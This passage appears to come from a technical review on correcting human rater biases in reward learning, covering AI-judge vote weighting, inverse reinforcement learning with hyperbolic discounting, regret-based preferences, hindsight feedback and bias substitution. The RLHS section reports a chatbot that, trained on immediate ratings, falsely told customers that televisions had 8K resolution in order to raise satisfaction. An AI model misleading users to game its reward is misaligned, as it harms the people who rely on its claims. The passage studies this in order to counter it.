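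In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimated raters' consistency on the PRISM dataset from their characteristics and found that it varied substantially between demographic groups. Weighting votes by such estimates would discount some groups' votes more than others, which risks treating a minority's values as error.

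A rater's consistency can also depend on what they are judging, which a single κ per rater would miss. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to eight people and 17 AI judges who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. Based on the scores that remained far from the models' predictions, the AI judges had more trouble with whether a summary was faithful to its source, and people had more trouble with coherence.

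### An AI judge that sets κ

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each vote its own κ, which the paper writes as β. An AI judge reads the prompt and both responses and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

κ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply κ falls around it. In the larger experiment, t was 0.40 and k was 30. A vote with D = 0.3 gets a κ of 0.95, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The formula therefore comes close to discarding any vote that the judge considers more likely than not to be biased.

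D depends on what the rater chose as well as on whether the question invites a mistake. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. A vote for the wrong answer should get a low κ, while a vote for the right answer should keep its full weight. On the smaller of the two datasets, a version that considered only the question got 9.4% of answers right, about the same as no correction, while a version that considered only the choice got 54.6%.

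The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, and the experiment used all of these biases except stereotyping. Horter and colleagues turned each question into a pair with one correct and one biased response. They constructed the labels themselves instead of collecting votes from human raters, normally assigning three votes to the biased response and one to the correct response.

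They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral gave the correct answer to 42.4% of the CogBias test questions. The results after training were:

| Biased votes per correct vote | Correct answers with κ = 1 | Correct answers with κ from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

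When biased votes outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, ordinary training made the model wrong almost every time. Setting κ to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for all votes, or choosing it at random, did no better. On BRU, the correction raised accuracy from about 10% to 49.2%. That was also 8.3 points above the untrained model, but this smaller gain could be due to chance because the test had only 21 questions.

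The method worked because one vote in four was correct. If the three biased votes get a κ of 0.05 and the correct one keeps a κ of 1, the fitted reward puts the correct response ahead by about 2.5. With κ = 1 for every vote, the biased response leads by 1.1. But lowering κ never reverses a vote, so if all four votes favored the biased response, each would still push its reward up, only more slowly. Subtracting the bias could reverse even a unanimous vote, but it requires knowing how large the bias is.

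The AI judge also determines what counts as an error. CogBias covers 29 biases after the exclusion, and the judge recognized some much better than others. On the 21 that it identified with over 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by more than 80 points compared with ordinary training. On the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the model improved by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also relied on 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge had things backwards, and then reversed its scores.

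Logic shows which answer to the Linda question is wrong. For CogBias, the experiment instead counted the option that scored lowest on CogBias's own measure of bias as correct. On an open-ended question about how to comfort someone, a developer would have little to check the judge against, and the judge's opinion could replace the raters' without anyone noticing. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. They respond that they discount only the kinds of choices that long-running psychological research has shown to be less rational. This justifies their list of biases better than it justifies the judge's verdict on a particular vote.

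### Errors that raters share

All these methods have trouble with errors that every rater makes, and checking agreement can make matters worse. Suppose two answers are evenly matched, so two raters agree 50% of the time. If a shared bias raises every rater's chance of picking the first answer to 65%, two raters will agree 54.5% of the time, and a developer might take the increase as a sign of better data.

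Common working conditions could produce such an error. If strained raters favor emotionally validating answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, this preference should grow as raters see more distressing material. It should also affect models' answers to people in distress much more than answers to neutral questions. Testing a reward model on held-out votes wouldn't reveal the problem if those votes came from the same strained raters.

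Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no test of this hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Researchers would sample at least five responses to each prompt and measure, for example, how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it contains relative to advice.

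The planned pilot would compare three successive versions of one model, Tulu 3 8B. It can show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained raters caused any difference it finds. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons in the second stage of that model's training, so a change at that stage might be unrelated to the working conditions of human raters. A model could also become warmer because its developer wanted it to.

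Testing the cause requires records of individual raters or a controlled experiment. With raters' identities and timestamps, a developer could check whether the same person's choices drift during a session, or whether many raters shift together after a change in workload. The analysis would have to account for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. Researchers could also compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such a study would need ethical review because it could retraumatize participants. Even a clear difference would show only that strain changes judgments. A developer who used that difference to correct the data would be assuming, reasonably, that the unstrained judgments are the right target.

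## Correcting for short-sighted and inconsistent planning

To correct for short-sightedness, a developer has to model how a person plans and infer the reward from their behavior. The developer can't simply subtract it, as they could a preference for long answers, because how much it reduces the value a person places on an outcome depends on how good and how far away the outcome is. Most research on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which mainly studies what people do rather than how they rate responses.

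### Inferring a reward from behavior

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm proposes a reward, works out how someone with that reward would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the reward until the two match as closely as possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics, which they use to predict the effects of new policies such as a lower tax on cars. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

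To work out how someone would act, the algorithm needs a planner. The usual one, which *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes as optimal behavior plus decision noise, adds up the future reward that each action leads to and picks actions with higher totals more often:

probability of an action ∝ exp(κ × total expected reward)

Here κ is choice consistency. The formula has no term for systematic errors, such as the daily lapses of a smoker who wants to quit.

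### A doughnut on the way to a meal

The impatient rater in the earlier example divided each benefit by one plus its delay, a rule called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a woman who discounts this way is three steps from a doughnut worth 12 to her and five steps from a healthy meal worth 20.

| Where she is | Felt value of the doughnut | Felt value of the meal | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
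| At the start | 12/4 = 3 | 20/6 = 3.33 | The meal |
| At the doughnut shop | 12/1 = 12 | 20/3 = 6.67 | The doughnut |

She sets out for the meal but eats the doughnut, even though neither reward has changed. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every step of delay, can't produce this reversal. Each step closer raises both values by the same proportion, so whichever option is worth more at the start is still worth more at the shop.

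If a person chooses a doughnut when a meal is only two steps away, an observer who assumes she plans well will conclude that she values the doughnut more than the meal. The observer becomes more confident each day she repeats the choice. An assistant that relied on this conclusion would direct her to doughnut shops.

An observer who models the discounting can infer less from the same choice. Eating the doughnut means that its value is more than a third of the meal's, so the meal is worth less than three times as much, and she could still prefer either one. But if the observer also knows that she would have ordered the meal if asked to choose before setting out, then a sixth of the meal's value is more than a quarter of the doughnut's, so the meal is worth more than 1.5 times as much. Together, the two choices put the ratio of the meal's value to the doughnut's between 1.5 and 3, and the true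 ratio is 1.67. The observer who assumes good planning has to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

Discounting alone doesn't determine what people do, because they may or may not predict that their preferences will change. Evans and colleagues model both cases. A naive planner assumes that she will later rank the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices correctly and plans around them.

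The woman in the example is naive. If she were sophisticated, she would know that she will give in to the doughnut if she walks past the shop. Suppose a detour avoids the shop but puts the meal six steps away. At the start, the meal would feel worth 20/7 = 2.86, less than the doughnut's 3, so she would knowingly go for the doughnut. If the meal were worth 24, it would feel worth 3.43 and she would take the detour. A naive planner with the same preferences would still walk past the shop and give in.

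False beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from behavior. Someone who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café may be avoiding temptation, or she may have first headed for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

Evans and colleagues therefore infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Each hypothesis specifies:

- what each restaurant is worth to the person
- what she believes about which ones are open
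- whether she discounts, and whether she is naive or sophisticated about it
- how steeply she discounts
- how consistently she chooses

The method calculates how likely the observed route is under each combination. It starts with equal weight on all values within a fixed range, then gives more weight to combinations that make the route likelier, producing a set of weighted explanations. In one map, a person walks toward the café but turns off into a doughnut shop, even though an identical shop was closer to where she started. The method infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut when she came near the shop.

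To check whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which places were open and saw two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Two smaller groups, who didn't get this information and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also favored those explanations.

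In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model that didn't account for inconsistent planning inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The experiment also couldn't show whether the model was accurate, since nobody knew what the fictional person really wanted. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than people's guesses about each other.

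### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

People have too many biases to list, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs behavior. Because the network is differentiable, they could adjust the planner to fit known rewards or adjust the rewards to fit a known planner.

They developed one method for each of their two alternative assumptions:

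- If the observer knows what the person wants on some tasks, the method learns the planner from those tasks, then holds it fixed while inferring rewards on the others.
- If the person is close to optimal, the method first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

The test used random mazes with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares, and 8,000 demonstrations from simulated planners. The six planners were an unbiased one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated the chance that a move would go as expected, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the greatest possible reward an observer could earn by acting on the inferred preferences, averaged separately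 over the six planners without noise and the six with it.

| What the observer does | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes unbiased but noisy planning | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, assuming it is close to optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
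| Assumes perfect planning, with an exact calculation instead of the network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner gave the best average results, mostly because it avoided a wrong assumption about noise. When the planners had no noise, learning did no better than assuming perfect planning, even though five of the six planners were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can do well in these mazes just by finding the best square, and that a biased planner reveals this square if it eventually gets there. The woman in the doughnut example never reaches her best outcome, so her behavior doesn't reveal it in this way.

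Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Knowing some rewards raised the score to about 98%, compared with about 76% for an observer who assumed unbiased noise. Assuming only that the planner was close to optimal gave no such gain, so the benefit depended on knowing some of what the person wanted.

Using a neural network also reduced the reward earned. With the unbiased, noise-free planner, the exact calculation earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 88.5%. Better networks might close this gap.

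One version fitted the planner and rewards from scratch, without first training on a perfect planner. It earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. But when Shah and colleagues moved the maze walls, it predicted 72.4% of the unbiased planner's next moves, more than any other method. The exact calculation recovered nearly all of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of those moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a planner and a reward can predict behavior well together even though the reward is useless on its own.

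Studies of real people therefore need more than good predictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) modeled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Its method trains several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, then estimates which planners best explain a person's choices in each situation. It predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%.

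However, the more realistic planner hardly changed the inferred reward. Its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 and 0.86, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Imitating people without inferring a reward also predicted their actions better (68.9% and 79.4%). Nobody knows what the participants truly valued, so these predictions can't show which reward was more accurate.

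### Why unlimited behavior may not be enough

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person plans may be unable to work out what would be best for that person. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this for hyperbolic and other forms of non-exponential discounting in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

In one of their examples, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. Each event comes one step after the last, and the person discounts future rewards by a factor of 1/(1 + delay).

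Before the planner buys the membership, the full plan feels worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercising feels worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home feels better. A naive planner buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

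Suppose an observer knows that the person is naive, knows the discount rule and κ, and can watch as many visits as necessary. Because choices are slightly noisy, their frequencies reveal the size of each difference in felt value. Buying leads going home by 1, and exercising trails going home by 1. But another set of rewards predicts exactly the same frequencies:

| Event | True reward | Alternative reward |
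|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterward | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

In the alternative, the person enjoys buying memberships, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. The felt value of buying is again 1, since she expects to go home afterward, and the felt value of exercising is −1. But the best plan is different. Without discounting, buying a membership and exercising has a total reward of 13 under the true rewards but 0 under the alternative ones, where buying a membership and going home has a total of 1. An assistant therefore can't tell from her behavior whether encouraging her to exercise would help her.

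This happens because her choice at the gym reveals the reward of exercising plus half the benefits, but the best plan depends on the reward of exercising plus all the benefits. If she didn't discount, her choice would reveal the sum the observer needs.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Unless the person's discount over the first step equals the one that defines the best plan, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behavior but a different best plan. The theorem doesn't imply that an algorithm will choose the wrong reward. An observer might reject a reward that makes buying memberships fun, but that would rely on an assumption about what people want rather than on anything learned from the behavior.

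The observer could learn more by asking her, one step before she reaches the gym, to commit to exercising or going home. At that point, she values exercising above going home by −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. The observer then has two equations, one for each delay, and only the true rewards for exercising and its benefits solve both. Watching more ordinary visits would never supply the second equation.

### Judging the total reward or the decision

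Raters who compare recordings of behavior have a planning problem too, because a short clip ends before its consequences are known. Reward learning usually assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they judge the decisions instead, by how far the behavior falls short of the best available. This shortfall is called regret. If actions have predictable effects, it is

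regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total still possible from its end)

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who judged only by total reward would have no preference. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who judges by regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

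Judgments based on totals can also leave the best behavior undetermined. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals by 4 without changing any votes. But the reward for each step is now 1 instead of -1, so the best plan is to wander forever instead of reaching the goal. Adding a constant was harmless when each response got a single score, but here the constant accumulates with every step.

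The study proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best behavior. Only clips without a mistake have zero regret, so they rank highest, and together they show the best actions in every situation.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught online workers the rewards in a delivery game, including $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 workers who passed a comprehension check. The regret model assigned their choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the model based on totals and 50% for guessing. Both models always led to nearly optimal deliveries with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer.

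The advantage in prediction is small, and the regret model makes a strong assumption about raters. To judge regret correctly, they have to know what the best action was and what will happen after the clip ends. A short-sighted rater may get this wrong, and a persuasive AI system can influence what the rater expects.

### Collecting feedback after the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot about televisions usually rates the conversation before the television arrives. The rating then depends on what the shopper expects, so the chatbot can raise it by making false promises. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences before asking for a rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them with a language model.

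In their main experiment, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one product or none. Buying a product that failed the requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. Buying a suitable product had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

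A language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for training. When it judged conversations immediately, training raised customer satisfaction but lowered average utility to below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer judged conversations only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, both satisfaction and utility rose.

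Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

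People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal that one was misleading them. Those ratings were about 1.1 points too high for the misleading chatbot and almost accurate for the honest one. Subtracting the average error from both would therefore have penalized the honest chatbot and only partly corrected the misleading one's rating.

The experiment tested how people reacted to the trained chatbots, but not whether hindsight feedback from people would train chatbots equally well. It also gave no new information to participants who bought nothing, so their second rating couldn't show whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

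Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even when it is inaccurate. As long as it doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine outcomes, false promises can't make those outcomes look better. But the chatbot still influences what people buy, so if the simulation overrates expensive televisions, the chatbot can earn more reward by recommending them, even without saying anything false.

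### Whether the later judgment should count

In the television experiment, there is a strong case for prioritizing the later judgment. The customer wanted 8K resolution all along and has now learned that the television lacks it. This meets Bernheim's test for a mistake, because the customer misunderstood the options and chose differently as a result.

Later judgments are less reliable when chance affects the outcome. Suppose some financial advice gains 1 in 90% of cases and loses 100 in the rest, for an average loss of 9.1, and other advice always breaks even. Raters who see one outcome of each and correctly pick the better result will prefer the risky advice 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score the risky advice 2.2 higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses a similar gamble to prove that reliable judgments of outcomes can fail to identify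 the best action. Showing raters the whole range of likely outcomes would be fairer than showing them one.

A judgment can also change without any new information. The woman in the doughnut example preferred the meal at the start and the doughnut at the shop, and an hour later she may wish she had eaten the meal. Always trusting the later judgment would favor the doughnut if we asked her at the shop and the meal if we asked her afterward. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences change over time like this, there is no longer one clear sense in which one plan is better than another.

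Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by treating undiscounted rewards as her real preferences. That seems reasonable over a five-step walk but is harder to defend over thirty years, when people may have good reasons to care more about the present. Hindsight feedback requires a similar decision about how long to wait before asking. A student might rate a demanding course poorly after a week, highly after the exam, and differently again after ten years at work.

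Before treating a changed rating as a correction, a developer could find out why it changed. One group of raters would learn relevant facts, such as the television's true resolution, before judging it, and another would judge it after using it for some time. If both groups give the same low rating, missing information probably explains the original error, and the developer can correct it by giving raters the facts at the start. If only the second group gives the low rating, the developer still has to decide whether those raters learned something about the television that no description could convey or came to want something different.

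## Testing whether a correction worked

Suppose the longer of two answers is better by 0.2 log-odds, and raters add another 0.5 because it is long. It leads by 0.7 and wins 67% of the votes. A developer who subtracts 0.8 for length puts the better answer 0.1 behind. The table compares this with other amounts, at β = 0.1:

| Amount subtracted for length | Corrected lead of the longer answer | Effect of optimization on its odds | Predicted vote share with the amount added back |
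|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | Multiplied by about 1,100 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Multiplied by 7.4 | 67% |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | Divided by 2.7 | 67% |

The last column is the same in every row, so we can't tell from the votes that 0.8 is too much. The over-corrected reward is closer to the true lead than the uncorrected one, missing it by 0.3 instead of 0.5, but it is the only one of the three that ranks the worse answer first.

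Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, distinguish two causes of over-correction. A developer may subtract too much, in which case subtracting less fixes the problem. Or the developer may subtract something partly useful, such as the detail that longer answers tend to contain, and then subtracting less generally doesn't help. To tell these apart, the developer can apply a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction and check whether any of them gives better responses than no correction. This test requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the bias.

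### Using the wrong model of a bias

A bias can be useful evidence if the observer models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, except that those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. The short-sighted drivers' behavior therefore revealed more about their preferences. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. The observer typically gave the true set a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven.

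The same thing happened in small random environments. Seven of the eight kinds of bias that Chan and colleagues tried had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, though many other settings revealed less. Random noise was one of the seven, because how often people make the worse choice shows how much better the other one is. This reason also applies to raters.

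The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased people as rational apart from noise, its inferences were sometimes worse than making none at all. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The observer wrongly becomes confident that the distant reward can't be much larger.

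Approximate models often did much better. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually beat one that assumed only noise, and so did a model that confused one form of short-sightedness with another. All this evidence comes from simulations, because nobody knows the true rewards of real people.

### When small modeling errors matter

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a slightly wrong model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the model predicts for someone with the same reward.

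In the worst case, a tiny error in modeling a person's choices can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person can pick any number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she values high or low numbers. She values low numbers but is oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 1, so she picks 1, and the observer infers that she values high numbers. If the interval is narrow enough, the observer's model describes her choices almost perfectly overall, yet the inference is completely wrong.

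This example needs a quirk located exactly where the observer happens to look, and she would rarely pick a number in that interval. It also needs a continuous range of actions, which a vote between two answers doesn't offer. Hong and colleagues therefore consider such cases unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

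where c measures how sharply the evidence favors the best-fitting reward over its neighbors. The condition roughly requires that an action which loses appeal as a reward rises doesn't regain it as the reward rises further. This can fail even in simple settings. In one small maze, going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound is fairly tight in the opening example. A model that ignores length bias predicts that an answer with a true lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the votes, when it actually wins 67%. The modeling error is only 0.029. With c at about 0.18, the bound allows a reward error of up to 0.57, and the actual reward error is 0.5. A modeling error this small can still matter a great deal, because at β = 0.1 a reward error of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 148. Since the bound is on the squared reward error, cutting the reward error to a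 tenth requires cutting the modeling error to about a hundredth.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model of the players from near-perfect play toward the players' actual behavior, the estimate of the pad's location became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test required inferring only one number.

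The bound also assumes that the reward is identified once the model of the person is right. A bias shared by all raters breaks this assumption if its size is unknown. The bound also uses the model's error at the true reward, which a developer can't observe. A developer who wrongly fixes the length bias at 0.8 will infer a lead of −0.1 and still predict the votes perfectly.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

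Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on length. They ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answering freely | 56% | 41% |

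Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift in both. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. The model can no longer earn reward through length, so training pushes it harder toward something else the reward model scores highly. Confidence is a plausible candidate, because dropping hedges shortens answers and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model find the right answer, so the loss of accuracy need not have come from the rise in confidence.

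A simplified model shows how substitution can work. Suppose that among the starting model's responses, longer ones tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3. The reward model adds 0.05 for each standard deviation of length. If both features follow a bell curve and the reward is linear, removing the length term changes average confidence by

−(correlation) × (reward removed) / β = 0.3 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.15 standard deviations

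The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but confidence rises because the reward for length had been keeping it low. By the same formula, removing the reward for length lowers quality if longer responses tend to be better.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with R-DPO, which applies a fixed penalty for length. At the published penalty strength, R-DPO raised the small model's use of Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

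They see the same pattern in their experiment with planted name biases, where declaring only woman-coded names weakened that correction and left the bias toward black-coded names in place. This is weaker evidence of substitution, because ordinary DPO had already pushed the undeclared bias almost to its limit and the result comes from a single training run.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish success from substitution or over-correction, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and change only the starting language model, so every test score stays the same. Yet training succeeds with one starting model, over-corrects with another,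 and shifts the bias to a different feature with a third.

Scores that depend only on rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction that changes the spread of the rewards can therefore change how strongly the model is optimized.

A developer can test a correction by examining what the language model writes after training with the corrected reward. This shows whether the correction worked if the developer can measure true quality and every unwanted feature that might have changed. In practice, the developer can show only that the features on a chosen list did not change.

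Lamparth and colleagues applied the length calibration by Huang and colleagues to five reward models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But those correlations pool answers to different prompts, while optimization compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On a set of math problems, all five still favored longer answers within prompts. When the researchers used the calibrated rewards to pick the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

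They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out substitution, and none measured how confident the trained language model had become. Twelve reported better results after training, so the missing evidence doesn't mean those corrections failed.

### What each kind of test can show

When researchers plant a bias, they know the right answer. If a method can't remove a planted bias, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. But BA-DPO's simulated raters voted according to the same formula that BA-DPO uses to correct them, so, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows only whether the method recovers what it was designed to recover. A harder test would plant a bias that the formula can't represent, such as a preference for length that is strong for essays and absent for code.

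Held-out votes can reveal a badly fitting model, but they contain the same bias as the training votes. In the opening example, over-correction lowers the reward's accuracy at predicting votes from 67% to 33%. The right correction also lowers accuracy when raters prefer the worse answer, so a fall in accuracy can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. The held-out gap shows whether the reward still follows the raters' taste for an attribute, but not how much of that taste it should follow.

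A second reward model can score thousands of responses cheaply, but it may have learned the same bias from similar data. If it also adds 0.5 for length, it will give lower scores to a model that has correctly stopped padding its answers. Removing the attribute before scoring helps when possible. Ferrara and colleagues could delete signatures and Markdown from responses, but removing length would change the rest of the answer.

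Factual accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the choice of test matters. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the harm appeared only on the test with free-form answers. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an answer is clear or a condolence message is kind.

Experts can judge some of these qualities and catch errors that other raters miss, but they may like long or confident answers as much as anyone else. They should compare answers from the corrected and uncorrected models without knowing which is which. Small differences take many votes to detect. In the opening example, unbiased experts would pick the longer answer 55% of the time, while the over-corrected reward implies 47.5%. Separating those figures by two standard errors takes about 180 independent votes.

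Asking raters again with more time can expose hasty mistakes, such as not noticing that an answer repeats itself. But raters may keep a biased preference or switch to a worse one. The developer also has to re-ask all the raters, whichever answer they first picked. Suppose each rater has a 67% chance of picking the longer answer each time. If the developer re-asks only those who picked it, about a third will switch by chance, which could be mistaken for proof that the first votes were biased. The developer can measure this chance switching by having a comparison group vote again without extra time. Hindsight feedback gives raters new facts as well as more time, so it doesn't test the effect of time alone.

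### An audit for a published correction

These questions apply to any published correction. The answers here are for BA-DPO's length correction on real raters.

1. What attribute did the developers declare, and how did they measure it? A response counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. The bias term ignores smaller differences.

2. What anchor fixes the part that the votes leave open? The anchor is the starting model's own tendency to write long answers.

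3. Who chose the anchor, and why? The researchers kept the method's default, since length has no natural target. They had fine-tuned the starting model on responses that most raters chose, so the anchor may already contain some of the bias.

4. How large was the measured tendency, and how much of it did the correction treat as bias? Long responses won by 0.99 log-odds. BA-DPO's shared bias term settled at about 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the larger one. The votes can't show whether either figure is right.

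5. How much of the bias remains after training? About half of the extra length that DPO had added remained, along with a small held-out gap. Neither has a known correct value.

6. What else changed? Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. Ferrara and colleagues tested three models from different families, but their main results don't include confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy, so substitution remains possible.

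7. Who judged quality, and could they share the bias? The judge was a reward model whose scores tended to rise with length, so BA-DPO's slightly lower score than DPO's on the larger model may reflect only its shorter answers. A blind comparison by people who need the answers, along with a factual test that allows free responses, would be better evidence.
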